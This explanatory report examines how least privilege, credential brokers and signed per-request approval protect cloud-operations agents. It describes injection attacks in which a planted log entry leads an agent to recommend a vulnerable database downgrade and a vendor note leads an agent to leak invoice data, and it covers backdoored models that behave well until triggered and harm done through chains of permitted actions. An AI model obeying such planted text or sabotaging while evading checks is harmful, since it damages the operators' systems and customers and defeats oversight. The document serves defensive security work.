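# Prompt injection and adversarial models against agents with cloud credentials: what least privilege stops and what it does not

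## Agents, credentials and the two threats

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output causes actions such as running a command or calling a cloud provider's interface. Companies use agents to operate cloud infrastructure, the rented servers, databases and networks on which their services run. The agent reads logs, works out why something broke, and suggests or makes the repair. This work requires permission to change live systems, which becomes dangerous if someone outside the company can steer the model with text it reads (prompt injection), or if the model itself works against its operator (an adversarial model). Security engineers usually respond with least privilege, the rule that each part of a system gets only the permissions its task needs. In the strict form, the model holds no credentials. It proposes a change, and separate software checks the proposal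 and carries it out. How much this protects depends on which threat is present and on what the checks let through.

### What an operations agent reads and how it acts

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a working cycle that most operations agents share. An alert starts the agent, for instance when a service returns too many errors. Over several rounds, the agent queries the company's monitoring tools for telemetry: logs (text records of single events), metrics (measurements over time, such as processor load) and traces (the path of one request through several services). Once it has a diagnosis, it reports a remedy to a human engineer or passes the remedy to another agent, which applies it through a command line.

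DevOps Agent, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), works in much the same way. It runs on AWS's agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore, and left preview in 2026, according to InfoQ's *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation* (2026). It reviews telemetry, recent deployments and configuration changes, according to AWS's DevOps & Developer Productivity Blog. The AWS News Blog describes its output as probable root causes with recommended mitigations. In December 2026 AWS released a successor, Ops Agent, which can also review changes before they reach production, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026).

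The model itself only produces text. A developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name and the values it takes. To make a tool call, the model writes a short structured passage with the tool's name and the values filled in. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, reads that passage, runs the matching code and adds the result to the model's input. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), a test of debugging agents, gave each model five tools: three that read logs and other stored data, one for AWS commands and one for shell commands. Its harness recorded the commands instead of running them, as any harness could. Because there is always a program between the model's output and a change to a server, an engineer can put a check in that program.

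A cloud provider also checks requests itself, and acts only on those that carry a credential, meaning a key, token or password that lets its holder act on a system. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) distinguishes authenticating, which is verifying the identity of whoever makes the request, from authorizing, which is granting a principal (the entity that holds permissions and is accountable for them) access to something. An agent's principal is usually an execution role, the cloud identity, with its permissions, under which the agent's program runs. Under the setup guide in AWS re:Post's *AWS DevOps Agent*, administrators create a dedicated role for each "Agent Space" (AWS's name for the boundary around what one agent may look at), with minimum permissions such as reading metrics and searching logs. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026)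 reports that late in 2026 AWS announced a service that gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity.

The people who use the agent have their own permissions, which AWS's *DevOps Agent IAM permissions* lists separately. An engineer with few permissions may therefore be using an agent that has many.

A credential identifies who is making a request but not the reason for it. If a sentence in a log leads the agent to open a network port, the provider receives a valid request from a valid role and carries it out. If the model can read the credential, it can also copy it into a message, and anyone who receives the message can then use the credential. Some designs therefore keep the credential in a credential broker, separate software that makes the authenticated call for the agent.

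### A web service and a stranger

The example from here on is an agent that looks after a public web service. It reads the service's logs and may propose changes to the firewall rules (which decide what network traffic reaches the servers), the number of servers, and the software versions they run. The attacker is a stranger on the internet with no account or password.

The stranger can still write to the logs by causing an error. Shah points out that when a visitor's input makes an application fail, the application typically logs the error with the input included in the message. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) lists other visitor-supplied strings that cloud logs keep word for word, including the names of stored objects, request parameters, and the field in which a browser identifies itself. Careful logging does not prevent this, because a faithful log preserves what the visitor sent. *Securing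 and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) likewise treats telemetry as a channel that an adversary can write to.

Pasquini and colleagues describe a complete attack on a very similar case. The attacker requests a product that does not exist and puts a sentence recommending a downgrade to MySQL 5.5, an old version of a database program, into the header field that normally names the referring page. The service logs an unknown-product error that includes the sentence. The attacker then sends a hundred requests to a missing page, which sets off an alert for too many errors that starts the agent. The agent reads the log and proposes the downgrade as the fix. MySQL 5.5 has a published security hole, which the attacker uses to break in.

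The attacker in this scheme does not know which model the company uses, or even whether a human approves the agent's proposals. The planted text offers a plausible cause and a plausible repair, which a tired engineer might also approve, and never tells the agent to abandon its task. Such an attack can benefit the attacker even if the model has no tools. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) assumes a similar outsider against a model that only labels security events, writes summaries and recommends responses. The attacker wants a summary that plays down the intrusion, so that the human analyst reacts late or not at all.

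### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker writes to the model, say in a chat window, and indirect when the text arrives in material the model reads while working, such as a web page, a job applicant's CV or the stranger's log entry.

Prompt injection resembles an older problem called SQL injection. Websites used to paste a visitor's input straight into a database command, so a visitor who typed the right characters could add commands of their own. Parameterised queries fix this by keeping the input separate, so that the database engine can never interpret it as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models may never get such a fix.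 Unlike a database engine, a model doesn't handle commands and data differently. It receives both as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and only predicts the next one.

Developers wrap each part of the input in tags that label it as a system instruction, a user's message or the output of a tool. They also train models to rank these, so that a model uses tool output as information and does not follow it as instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models distinguish the parts internally according to these labels. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which tag a passage carried. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect on that activity. They then ran it over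 a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the classifier gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with every tag removed, and 85% with the entire conversation tagged as the user's words.

The style of the text therefore determined the result, and the tag had almost no effect. This is bad for security because the attacker controls the style, while the developer controls the tag. Ye and colleagues also linked this to behaviour by planting forged reasoning in prompts. When another model reworded the forgeries to remove the characteristic style but keep the argument, the share of successful attacks fell from 61% to 10%. All six models they attacked came from OpenAI, and none was newer than the GPT-5 family, so the result is better evidence about the mechanism than about today's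 models.

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defined this separation and gave a way to estimate it. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the model architecture to improve it. An ordinary model turns instructions and data into vectors in the same way, while ASIDE rotates the vectors for data so that the two differ from the start. Its models score better on separation, but they are still far from offering the guarantee that a parameterised query does.

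Logs can be sanitized, which is an older kind of remedy, because they have a known structure and diagnosis seldom depends on what visitors typed. Pasquini and colleagues built a filter that sanitizes telemetry before the agent reads it, and in their experiments it blocked the attacks without hurting the agent's normal work. Such a filter has to catch every place where an outsider's words can end up, and it assumes that the danger comes from outside.

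### When the model is the adversary

An adversarial model is one that itself pursues harmful actions, either because someone tampered with it or because its training left it with aims its operator does not share. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who can edit the weights file or slip chosen examples into the training data can change that behaviour, and engineers call the result poisoned weights. A careful saboteur would add a hidden trigger, so that the model works normally until a particular string or date appears in its input. For the web-service agent, the trigger could be a build number in a log line. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions would find none, and tests that did not include that number would not reveal the sabotage.

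A model can also develop harmful aims without sabotage. Developers train models by rewarding outputs that score well, but the score only approximates what they want. A model may therefore learn to pursue something that earned high scores in training but differs from the operator's purpose in use. If it can also tell tests from real work, its good behavior in tests is weak evidence of how it will behave in real work. The likelihood of this is hard to estimate for a given model, but a designer doesn't need to know it to assess what such a model could do.

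An attacker using prompt injection has to redirect a model that otherwise does its job, and often fails. Plain injections rarely worked on most of the models that Ye and colleagues set to summarizing a web page, and the models Shah tested ranged from never running the planted command to running it most of the time. It therefore makes sense to measure how often injection succeeds and to lower that rate with training and filters, though a low rate is less reassuring than it looks when the attacker can easily send another malformed request.

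The designer must assume that an adversarial model will behave impeccably until the worst moment, then take the worst action available to it. The success rate in injection tests does not limit this risk, because the tests measure how well a model resists planted commands, and an adversarial model does not need them to cause harm. Cleaning the logs does not help either, nor does training the model to ignore commands in them if training is what made it adversarial. Only controls outside the model still help, so the designer needs to examine which actions they allow.

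David C reaches nearly the same conclusion by considering injection alone. He argues that if a model can call tools, the designer should assume an injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to those tools. He also cites a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing text from some party should drop to that party's privileges. This rule would severely limit the web-service agent. Its logs can contain text from anyone, and members of the public may not change the firewall, so the agent could not change it either and would have little left to do. Letting the agent propose changes that other software checks is a compromise with the rule. The rule would not stop an adversarial model, which can misbehave without reading a stranger's text.

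### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The principles behind such checks are half a century old. Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight, which they meant more as warnings to designers than as absolute rules. Under least privilege, every program and every user works with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They valued this mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, but also because it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. Under complete mediation, the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. This requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. It also makes reusing the result of an earlier check suspect, because permissions may have changed since.

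For the web-service agent, least privilege would mean a role that can read this service's logs but cannot create user accounts or open the customer database. Complete mediation would mean that every path to the servers goes through the check. If the agent also has a command line with a stored key on it, checking its proposals provides very little protection, because the agent can use the key to bypass the check.

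A system can check every request and still fail if it checks the wrong party's authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

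The user had no right to write to BILL. The compiler did, but for another purpose, and it had no way to specify to the operating system whose authority applied to which file. A program that someone with less authority can lead into misusing its own authority is called a confused deputy. Hardy rejected the obvious patches. The compiler could not refuse every file in SYSX, because some users might have legitimate access to that directory. A special rule for BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed and need revising whenever someone added a new one.

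The agent's execution role corresponds to the compiler's licence, and the stranger who writes in the log corresponds to the user who typed the name of the billing file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies an object and permits its use. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, the user would supply one for the debugging file, and a user without one for BILL could not direct output there. This works because the compiler's code always uses the first capability for statistics and the second for debugging output. A language model has no such fixed code to separate the operator's instructions from the stranger's, which is why David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", whose risk a designer can reduce but not remove.

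Hardy briefly mentions a related problem, the Trojan horse, in which a hostile program abuses the authority its user gives it. An adversarial model is in the same position as that program. Tickets also give partial protection against this threat. A hostile compiler with a ticket only for STAT could not have reached the billing file, but it could have filled STAT with false statistics.

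## How a design keeps credentials away from the model

### What happens to a secret that the model has seen

The simplest way to let an agent work in a cloud account is to put a key where the agent can read it, such as in its instructions, a tool's settings, or a file on the machine where it runs. The surrounding software then treats the key like any other text. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists where copies end up: the conversation history, execution logs, the memory an agent keeps between sessions, code that the model writes, and error messages. Engineers built most of these systems to keep text and make it easy to find. Deleting the original message leaves the copies in place, so the owner has to replace the key.

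Kenney and colleagues describe the danger as a chain of five stages. Someone introduces a credential, and the systems around the model copy it. Then an injection, or an ordinary model error, leads to its disclosure or misuse. The credential authorizes whatever its permissions allow, and it keeps working outside the agent for anyone who has a copy. A design can remove the first two stages completely by never letting the credential into the agent. It needs other controls to limit what the agent can do with its legitimate access.

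Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, measured how often agent skills leak credentials. A skill is a package of written instructions and code that gives an agent a new ability. The researchers sampled 17,022 skills from a public marketplace, searched them for exposed secrets, and ran the suspicious ones in a sandbox with fake credentials. They found leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1%. Of these, 83 were malicious, and the rest leaked credentials through carelessness.

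Debugging output caused 1,007 of the 1,371 careless leaks. A programmer who prints a key to the terminal while testing normally shows it to nobody else. But agent frameworks capture whatever a program prints and add it to the model's input, so anyone who can question the model can ask for the key. Leaked keys were also hard to remove, because keys developers had deleted from the original repositories survived in more than 50 independent copies. The 3.1% describes skills that anyone can publish, so it is a poor estimate for a company's own operations agent. However, that agent's harness also feeds tool output to the model, so a careless print statement would have the same effect.

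### Four layers

A design that avoids this has four layers: custody, narrow permissions, per-request authorization and separate execution.

Custody means that a credential broker holds the keys. The agent names the connection it wants to use, and the broker adds the key after the request has left the agent's program. A broker that holds every key in the company is an attractive target, so Kenneth Hartman, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, splits it in two. His Credential Broker for Agents, which he has proposed as an internet standard, has a decision point that evaluates requests but holds no secrets, and a delivery point that issues credentials only with the decision point's signed approval. The split protects the delivery point less, since an attacker who fully controlled it could presumably issue credentials without approval.

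Hartman's agent receives a token that expires within seconds or minutes. The broker ties the token to the agent's cryptographic identity, so a stolen copy is useless elsewhere. In the strict form of the design, the agent does not receive a token at all.

Keeping a key in a vault does not limit what the key can do. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats from 1 to 25 before and after adding a vault. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The scores are the judgement of engineers at Corvic AI, which makes the vault, so the smaller drop is more credible than the larger one.

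AWS advises developers to assume that an agent could use any permission they grant it, whatever they intended. Narrow permissions reduce this risk. A role sets the most an agent can do. When the agent's code requests a temporary credential, it can attach a session policy that limits the credential further for a single tool. AWS allows only what both the role and the session policy permit. If the role can read and delete files but the session policy covers only reading, the tool can only read. A security team can also attach a permissions boundary, which caps the role's permissions even if a developer later adds more.

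Per-request authorization checks each proposed action and its values against fixed rules, outside the model and before anything runs. This is different from giving the agent a short list of tools. Suppose the web-service agent has a single tool for firewall changes, which takes a port number and a range of source addresses. Giving the agent this tool makes every combination of port and addresses available. Per-request authorization then decides whether each requested combination is allowed. The rules could allow encrypted web traffic from the company's own network and refuse remote login from the whole internet, although both requests use the same tool and the same role.

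The safest version is default-deny, where the checker refuses any call that no rule explicitly allows. The allowed actions and their values form the permitted set. Companies can write these rules in existing policy languages like Cedar, which AWS uses in AgentCore. According to AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, the AgentCore gateway can inspect each call's individual parameters.

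In separate execution, software other than the agent's program carries out the approved change, using a short-lived credential created for that change. If the agent's program made the change itself, it would need a standing credential, which stays valid between tasks, and it could use that credential to make changes nobody had approved.

### A firewall rule on its way to the cloud

Jun He and Deying Yu have published the most detailed version of the full design. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) describes the approval system, which decides whether a proposal may go ahead, and *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a second system that carries it out.

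Suppose the web-service agent finds that other machines inside the company cannot reach the service. It proposes opening port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, to the internal address range 10.0.0.0/16. The approval system turns this into a contract with fixed fields:

$$C = (op, target, params, constraints, risk\_level)$$

The operation is to add a rule for incoming traffic, and the target is the firewall group that protects the web servers. The parameters are port 443 and the address range, and the constraints are the limits company policy sets on such values. The risk level records how much scrutiny the proposal received. Because each field has a definite value, ordinary software can compare the proposal with the rules and, later, with the request submitted for execution.

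The approval system collects the evidence behind the proposal, such as telemetry and incident tickets, and scores the possible consequences:

$$\mathcal{R}(C) = \alpha B + \beta P + \gamma D + \delta I + \eta U$$

Here $B$ measures how many resources the change affects, $P$ the extra privileges it requires, $D$ the sensitivity of the data, $I$ the difficulty of undoing it, and $U$ the uncertainty of the evidence. The Greek letters are weights that security engineers tune using past incidents. A higher score leads to stricter review, which can include a human signature. In He and Yu's example, a proposal to open port 22, used for remote login, to the whole internet is vetoed at this stage.

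Fixed rules cannot always settle whether a change makes sense, so *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) uses a panel of models from different families, each with a role such as security auditor or database administrator. In a test on 500 invented infrastructure changes, unsafe approvals fell from 18.5% with a single model to 0.3% with the panel. These figures exclude the ambiguous scenarios, where reviewers would be most likely to disagree. The panel also reads the evidence, so a stranger's log entry could influence the reviewers too, an attack that He and Yu include in their threat model. Even a broker that enforces approvals reliably could therefore enforce a bad one.

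If the proposal passes, the approval system issues a signed certificate:

$$\Omega = (cid, C, E_{admit}, T_{valid}, P_{ver}, \rho_{rev}, nonce, issuer, \sigma_{SAB})$$

The certificate contains an identifier, the contract, the evidence at the time of approval, a validity period, the policy version, the current value of a revocation counter, a single-use number (the nonce), the name of the issuer and the signature. The agent's program then asks the broker to execute the change. The broker does so only if the following predicate is true. The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", and its large form joins the seven checks whose names stand in the braces:

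$$V = \text{Scopeable}(C, Platform) \wedge \bigwedge_{i} \Phi_i, \qquad i \in \{sig, match, time, policy, rev, drift, replay\}$$

In words, all eight conditions must hold, and a single failure stops the change.

| Condition | What the broker checks | How the firewall change could fail |
|---|---|---|
| $\Phi_{sig}$ | The approval system really signed this certificate | Someone edited the certificate |
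| $\Phi_{match}$ | The request has the certificate's identifier and nonce, and fits its contract | The certificate covers port 443 but the request names port 22 |
| $\Phi_{time}$ | The request falls within the validity period | The request arrives too late |
| $\Phi_{policy}$ | The policy version is still current | The company has since changed its firewall policy |
| $\Phi_{rev}$ | The revocation counter has not moved | The security team has cancelled outstanding approvals |
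| $\Phi_{drift}$ | The live system still resembles the evidence | Someone has removed the part of the network concerned |
| $\Phi_{replay}$ | Nobody has used this nonce before | The program submits the same approval twice |
| Scopeable | The cloud platform or the broker's proxy can enforce every constraint | Nothing on the route can restrict the port number |

Several of these conditions exist because an earlier check may no longer be valid by the time an approved action is executed. He and Yu use one global counter for revocation. Raising it by one invalidates every certificate issued before then, which is quick in an emergency but also cancels sound approvals.

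For changed state, the broker takes the facts relevant to the contract, measures how far they have moved since approval, and compares the distance with a tolerance:

$$\text{Distance}(\text{Project}(E_{admit}), \text{Project}(S_t)) \leq \epsilon_C$$

$S_t$ is the live state and $\epsilon_C$ is the tolerance for this contract. In a simulated workload with the tolerance set to zero, the broker refused every request whose target had changed in the background, which was 4.2% of requests. These changes included edits to descriptions and tags, so a tolerance of zero could cause false denials (refusals of legitimate actions), such as blocking a sound firewall change because a colleague had corrected a label.

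To prevent replay, the broker records the nonce in a database before it does anything else. If it then crashes and cannot determine whether the change went through, it treats the certificate as used, and the agent has to request a new one.

Once all the conditions hold, the broker requests a temporary AWS credential that can only add incoming rules to this one firewall group. Like Hardy's capability, this credential specifies both an object and a permitted use. AWS's permission system may not be able to restrict the port or address range in the call, so a proxy belonging to the broker checks both against the contract before forwarding the request. The broker then signs a record of the outcome.

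AWS issues this kind of credential for at least 15 minutes, although the firewall call takes less than a tenth of a second. In Kubernetes, the broker's credentials last only 60 seconds. If only the proxy enforces the port limit, someone who stole the AWS credential could try to open other ports on the same group, so the owner has to configure the account to refuse calls that don't come through the proxy.

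### What the checks cost

He and Yu built a prototype and timed 5,000 trials of each configuration against live AWS and Kubernetes services, sending one request at a time. All figures in the table are in milliseconds.

| | Kubernetes change | AWS firewall change |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call without the broker, median | 12.5 | 85.0 |
| Added by the broker, median | 28.2 | 136.9 |
| Part spent reading the live state | 12.1 | 85.3 |
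| Part spent obtaining the credential | 12.1 | 46.7 |
| Part spent reserving the nonce | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Added by the broker, 99th percentile | 47.1 | 284.1 |

Checking the signature and matching the request to the contract takes less than 0.3 milliseconds. Almost all the delay comes from calls to other services. The AWS total of 136.9 milliseconds is somewhat uncertain, because He and Yu's conclusion gives 195. The gap comes from the time to obtain an AWS credential, which is 46.7 milliseconds in their tables but 105.2 in their text. Either total is trivial for a firewall change that follows minutes of diagnosis.

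The limit on request volume could matter more in a large company. The prototype handled up to 820 Kubernetes requests per second but only 240 on AWS, where the token service began rejecting further requests.

He and Yu also tested the broker on nine kinds of fault, including uncertified changes, mismatched requests, reused nonces and forbidden parameter values, with 1,000 cases of each. The broker refused every case. Each fault violates a condition that the broker checks, so the result shows that the code follows its rules but is little evidence of how the broker handles attacks that the rules overlook. The researchers simulated the network failures and crashes instead of causing them in a live account.

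The tests also showed a short delay in revocation. The broker refreshes its copy of the counter every five seconds, and it took up to 5.2 seconds to refuse all the revoked certificates. An approval that the security team cancels in an emergency could still take effect during that time.

### What follows by construction

A model that never receives a key cannot reveal it, however the model behaves. Withholding the key therefore protects it from being revealed by the model equally well whether the model is following instructions injected through a log entry or pursuing adversarial aims it picked up in training.

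He and Yu prove a corresponding theorem for actions. Under their assumptions, an untrusted agent cannot change the production system unless its request satisfies the conditions above. The proof covers the possible ways around these conditions: avoiding the broker, using a forged or reused certificate, using an expired or revoked one, requesting something different from what the certificate covers, and relying on a constraint that nothing can enforce. Each would contradict one of the broker's checks or one of the assumptions. The reasoning is simple, so in practice the guarantee depends on whether the assumptions hold.

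The design assumes that the agent has no second route to the cloud interface, such as a command line with a stored key. AWS therefore recommends that agents reach its services through dedicated tool servers where possible. The metadata service, a local address that supplies credentials to programs on a cloud server, can also be a second route, so the web-service agent's execution role should only allow it to read telemetry and submit proposals.

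The cloud account must also refuse changes from identities other than the broker's. On AWS, He and Yu do this with organization-wide rules that deny high-risk changes unless the request comes from the broker's role or from a session that the broker has tagged with the certificate's details. In Kubernetes, a program rejects changes to protected resources that lack the broker's annotations. Human engineers still need emergency access, so they use separate credentials that the agent cannot reach. He and Yu acknowledge that this is complicated to introduce in an older environment, because administrators have to cover every route by which a change can arrive.

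Finally, the broker, its signing keys and its policy must be beyond the model's reach. The web-service agent may propose new software versions, so if the broker ran on the servers that agent maintains, an approved update could replace the broker. He and Yu assume the broker runs in an isolated environment. They also accept that a broker outage stops every change by every agent, which could be awkward during an incident.

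Even if all the assumptions hold, the guarantee about secrets covers only the secrets that the broker holds. If an application prints its database password in an error message, the agent will read it in the log. Kenney and colleagues therefore list removing secrets from telemetry as a separate requirement. The guarantee about actions is also limited. He and Yu do not claim that an approved proposal is safe, and a model can still propose harmful values that the rules allow.

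### Official advice

Security organizations now broadly recommend this design. According to Kenney and colleagues, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, advised developers in 2025 to handle privileged functions in code instead of giving the model tokens. It also advised running tools with the user's own permissions and keeping those permissions to a minimum. OWASP's separate list of risks for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, includes hard-coded and long-lived credentials and secrets left in a model's memory or in logs.

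In September 2026, specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organization, published joint guidance for companies that run agents. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* quotes its central rule, "The model is never the control." The guidance calls denying tool calls by default the most critical architectural pattern for agent security. AWS's *Agentic security*, which introduces the same guidance, adds that each agent should have its own identity with temporary credentials, and that the system should authorize every request independently.

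When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked in January 2026 how to secure agents, AWS argued that the controls should sit in a "security box" outside the agent, because an injection can override a developer's instructions. All of the agent's contact with the world would pass through this box. AWS expects that specialized AI agents might one day replace some of the fixed controls.

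This agreement is evidence of what practitioners consider sound, but it doesn't come from trials. AWS also sells the gateway and policy service that its advice calls for. The argument from how the design works is a better reason to accept the rule, because anyone can check it.

### The difficulty of writing down what an agent needs

Least privilege requires someone to know which permissions a program needs. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue that this knowledge is missing for agents. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list its permissions in advance and others can check the list against the code. An agent has no such fixed code, only a task in ordinary language that may change at any time.

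Their example is an agent that has to post a comment on one numbered issue on GitLab, a site where programmers manage code. It only needs to open that page and write in the comment box. Nobody could have written a policy that narrow before hearing the task. Then the user asks for a summary of the issue. The system could clear the agent's context and work out a new policy, which is safe but makes the agent forget what it has done. Or it could keep the context and adjust the policy while the model can still see text written by strangers.

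This problem is even harder for the web-service agent. Its task begins with an alert, and only the diagnosis shows whether the repair involves the firewall, the number of servers or a software version. If its diagnosis automatically determined its permissions, the stranger who writes to the logs could influence which permissions it received.

AWS recommends that the owner decide how much damage would be acceptable if the agent acted outside its intended use, which is often easier than predicting what the agent will need. The owner of the web service does not know what will break next, but does know that no repair should open remote login to the whole internet or delete the customer database. The owner can set these limits before any alert arrives. Because they allow more than any single task requires, they limit the damage but fall short of least privilege in the strict sense.

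Hartman instead narrows access step by step. In his example, an agent reads performance metrics, queries a database, creates a ticket and notifies the engineer on call. It requests a new credential for each step, and the one for the metrics is read-only and lasts 60 seconds. He argues that an attacker who hijacks the agent during the first step gets only this credential, because the other three do not exist yet. But the hijacked agent can request the next one. The protection then depends on the decision point, which compares the request with the agent's usual behaviour and requires human approval for riskier operations. Somebody still has to write rules about what is appropriate, although these rules can now cover single steps.

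Separating reading from changing also helps. A diagnosis may lead almost anywhere, but the web-service agent can propose only three kinds of change, few enough for an engineer to write careful rules for each. Most of the unpredictability then concerns what the agent may read. Broad reading is also risky, and the SANS and AWS specialists warn against any agent that combines sensitive data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The web-service agent has to read untrusted content, so if its logs also contain customer data, it should have no way to send messages outside the company.

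Rules also need to apply to actions whose effects the checker can identify. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent operating a web browser produces clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks is of little use. One research system, ceLLMate, therefore checks the messages that the browser sends to the website, which show what the clicks do. Rules are easier to apply to an operations agent with specific tools, because a proposal to change a firewall names the operation, the target and the values. If a tool can run any shell command, the checker has to work out what an arbitrary piece of code will do.

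For the longer term, Christodorescu and colleagues propose policy languages that let software calculate how a new rule changes an agent's total privileges, and methods for predicting a safe policy from a task description. They present both as open research problems. AWS already lets teams describe a Cedar policy in ordinary language and review the formal version. This makes rules easier to write, but teams still have to work out which rules are right.

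A company can also learn the right permissions from experience. AWS suggests that humans at first decide on all high-consequence actions, while the company records what the agent recommended, what the human decided and what happened. If the agent's record is good for one type of operation, the company can stop requiring prior approval for it. This is reasonable for an agent that makes unintentional mistakes, but an adversarial model could build a good record before doing harm. AWS would probably keep some limits for the foreseeable future however well an agent performs, because certain actions have consequences that no company should accept.

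## What a model can still do with permitted requests

Even when a company has built the whole design correctly, the model chooses which permitted actions to propose and when. Harm within permissions is damage caused entirely by permitted actions.

### The worst permitted action

Let $A$ be the permitted set and $s$ the state of the system, meaning its current load, software versions and so on. If $h(a, s)$ is the damage that action $a$ does in state $s$, the worst outcome of a single proposal is

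$$H(A, s) = \max_{a \in A} h(a, s)$$

Least privilege makes $A$ smaller, which can lower this maximum but never raise it. The maximum falls to zero only if every permitted action is harmless in state $s$, and a guarantee requires this to hold in every state the system might reach. Most useful actions on a live system are harmful in some state. The model can also propose nothing, which no rule can prevent and which is harmful when the service needs a repair.

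The number of servers is the simplest case (the figures are invented). The service needs 10 servers, each costs 0.50 dollars an hour, and the rules allow any number from 4 to 40. If the model chooses 40, the company pays 30 × 0.50 × 24 = 360 dollars a day for 30 servers it doesn't need. If the model chooses 4, the service loses 60% of the capacity it needs and many customers get errors. Both proposals use a permitted operation on the right target with a permitted value.

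The owner can greatly reduce the possible harm with one line of configuration, by tightening the bounds to between 8 and 14 servers. The worst waste is then four unneeded servers, or 48 dollars a day, and the worst shortage is 20%. These limits hold only for the level of demand the owner had in mind. If a real surge requires 20 servers, the checks refuse the correct proposal, which is a false denial, and the largest number they allow leaves the service 30% short. A harmful model could choose 8 during the same surge and leave the service 60% short, as bad as the worst shortage under the loose bounds on a normal day.

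The checker could instead set its bounds according to load, allowing, say, 20% either side of what current traffic requires. This is probably a better rule for most services, but it requires a trustworthy measurement of load. An outsider can raise the measured traffic by sending more, and if the service's own software reports the measurements, a new version could change them.

Shortening the list of operations doesn't remove the problem either. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a system for responding to security alerts in which the model can only pick from a closed list of intents. Other software turns the chosen intent into a fixed command template and validates each argument. In live attack exercises, the model still named imprecise targets and drifted from the intended response. The software intercepted both failures before any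 command ran, but a fixed rule couldn't catch a wrong machine that was also a permitted target. In an industrial plant, the same kind of recommendation can trip a relay or stop a controller, so $h$ can be very large for an action that is routine in an office network.

### Other forms of harm within permissions

A software version can be safe when the company approves it and dangerous a year later. If the rules let the agent install any release the company has signed, it can install last year's release even after researchers have published a security hole in it. The attack by Pasquini and colleagues, in which a planted log entry recommends an old MySQL version, would get past such a rule if the old version were still allowed. Forbidding all downgrades would stop this, but going back to the previous release is the standard repair when a new one breaks. The example agent described by He and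 Yu proposes a rollback as one of its repairs, and they warn that it may reintroduce vulnerabilities. Somebody therefore has to withdraw approval from old versions as holes become public, and it is easy to fall behind.

Steps that are harmless alone can also be harmful together. Say one release of the web service has a diagnostic page on port 8080 that asks for no password. This is safe while the firewall blocks the port, and opening the port is safe while nothing answers on it. A checker that considers each proposal separately could approve both, after which anyone who can reach the server can read its internal data. For $n$ steps, the worst harm is

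$$H_n(A, s) = \max_{a_1, \dots, a_n \in A} h(a_1, \dots, a_n; s)$$

Together, the steps can do far more harm than the sum of what each would do separately, which in this example is zero. He and Yu give a longer chain in which an operations agent opens a firewall, widens a role, rolls back a service and exports the logs. *ChainWatch* (2026), which proposes a detector for such chains, cites attacks that combined individually clean tool calls and succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-4.1. That model is old, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. A checker that considers one request at a time faces the same difficulty whatever the model.

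An agent can also leak data through an allowed channel. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted and the auditor is an approved recipient, so the only problem with the request is where the file's contents came from. Approving a destination is riskier when many people share it, because a rule that permits uploads to a public code-hosting site may also permit uploads to a stranger's account there.

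Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records every tool call and links each file the agent writes to the history of everything that went into it. When the agent asks to send a file, the monitor compares this history with the user's original restriction. In scripted tests, it caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. Without memory of those steps, it caught 16. It caught 60 against a fixed set of attacks adapted to it, and 51 when some event records were missing.

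Few other systems attempt this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and proposed seven requirements for agent authorization. The least satisfied requirement was a limit on how much information an agent can accumulate and combine across a task, and the review found no mechanism that tied this limit to what the user originally asked for.

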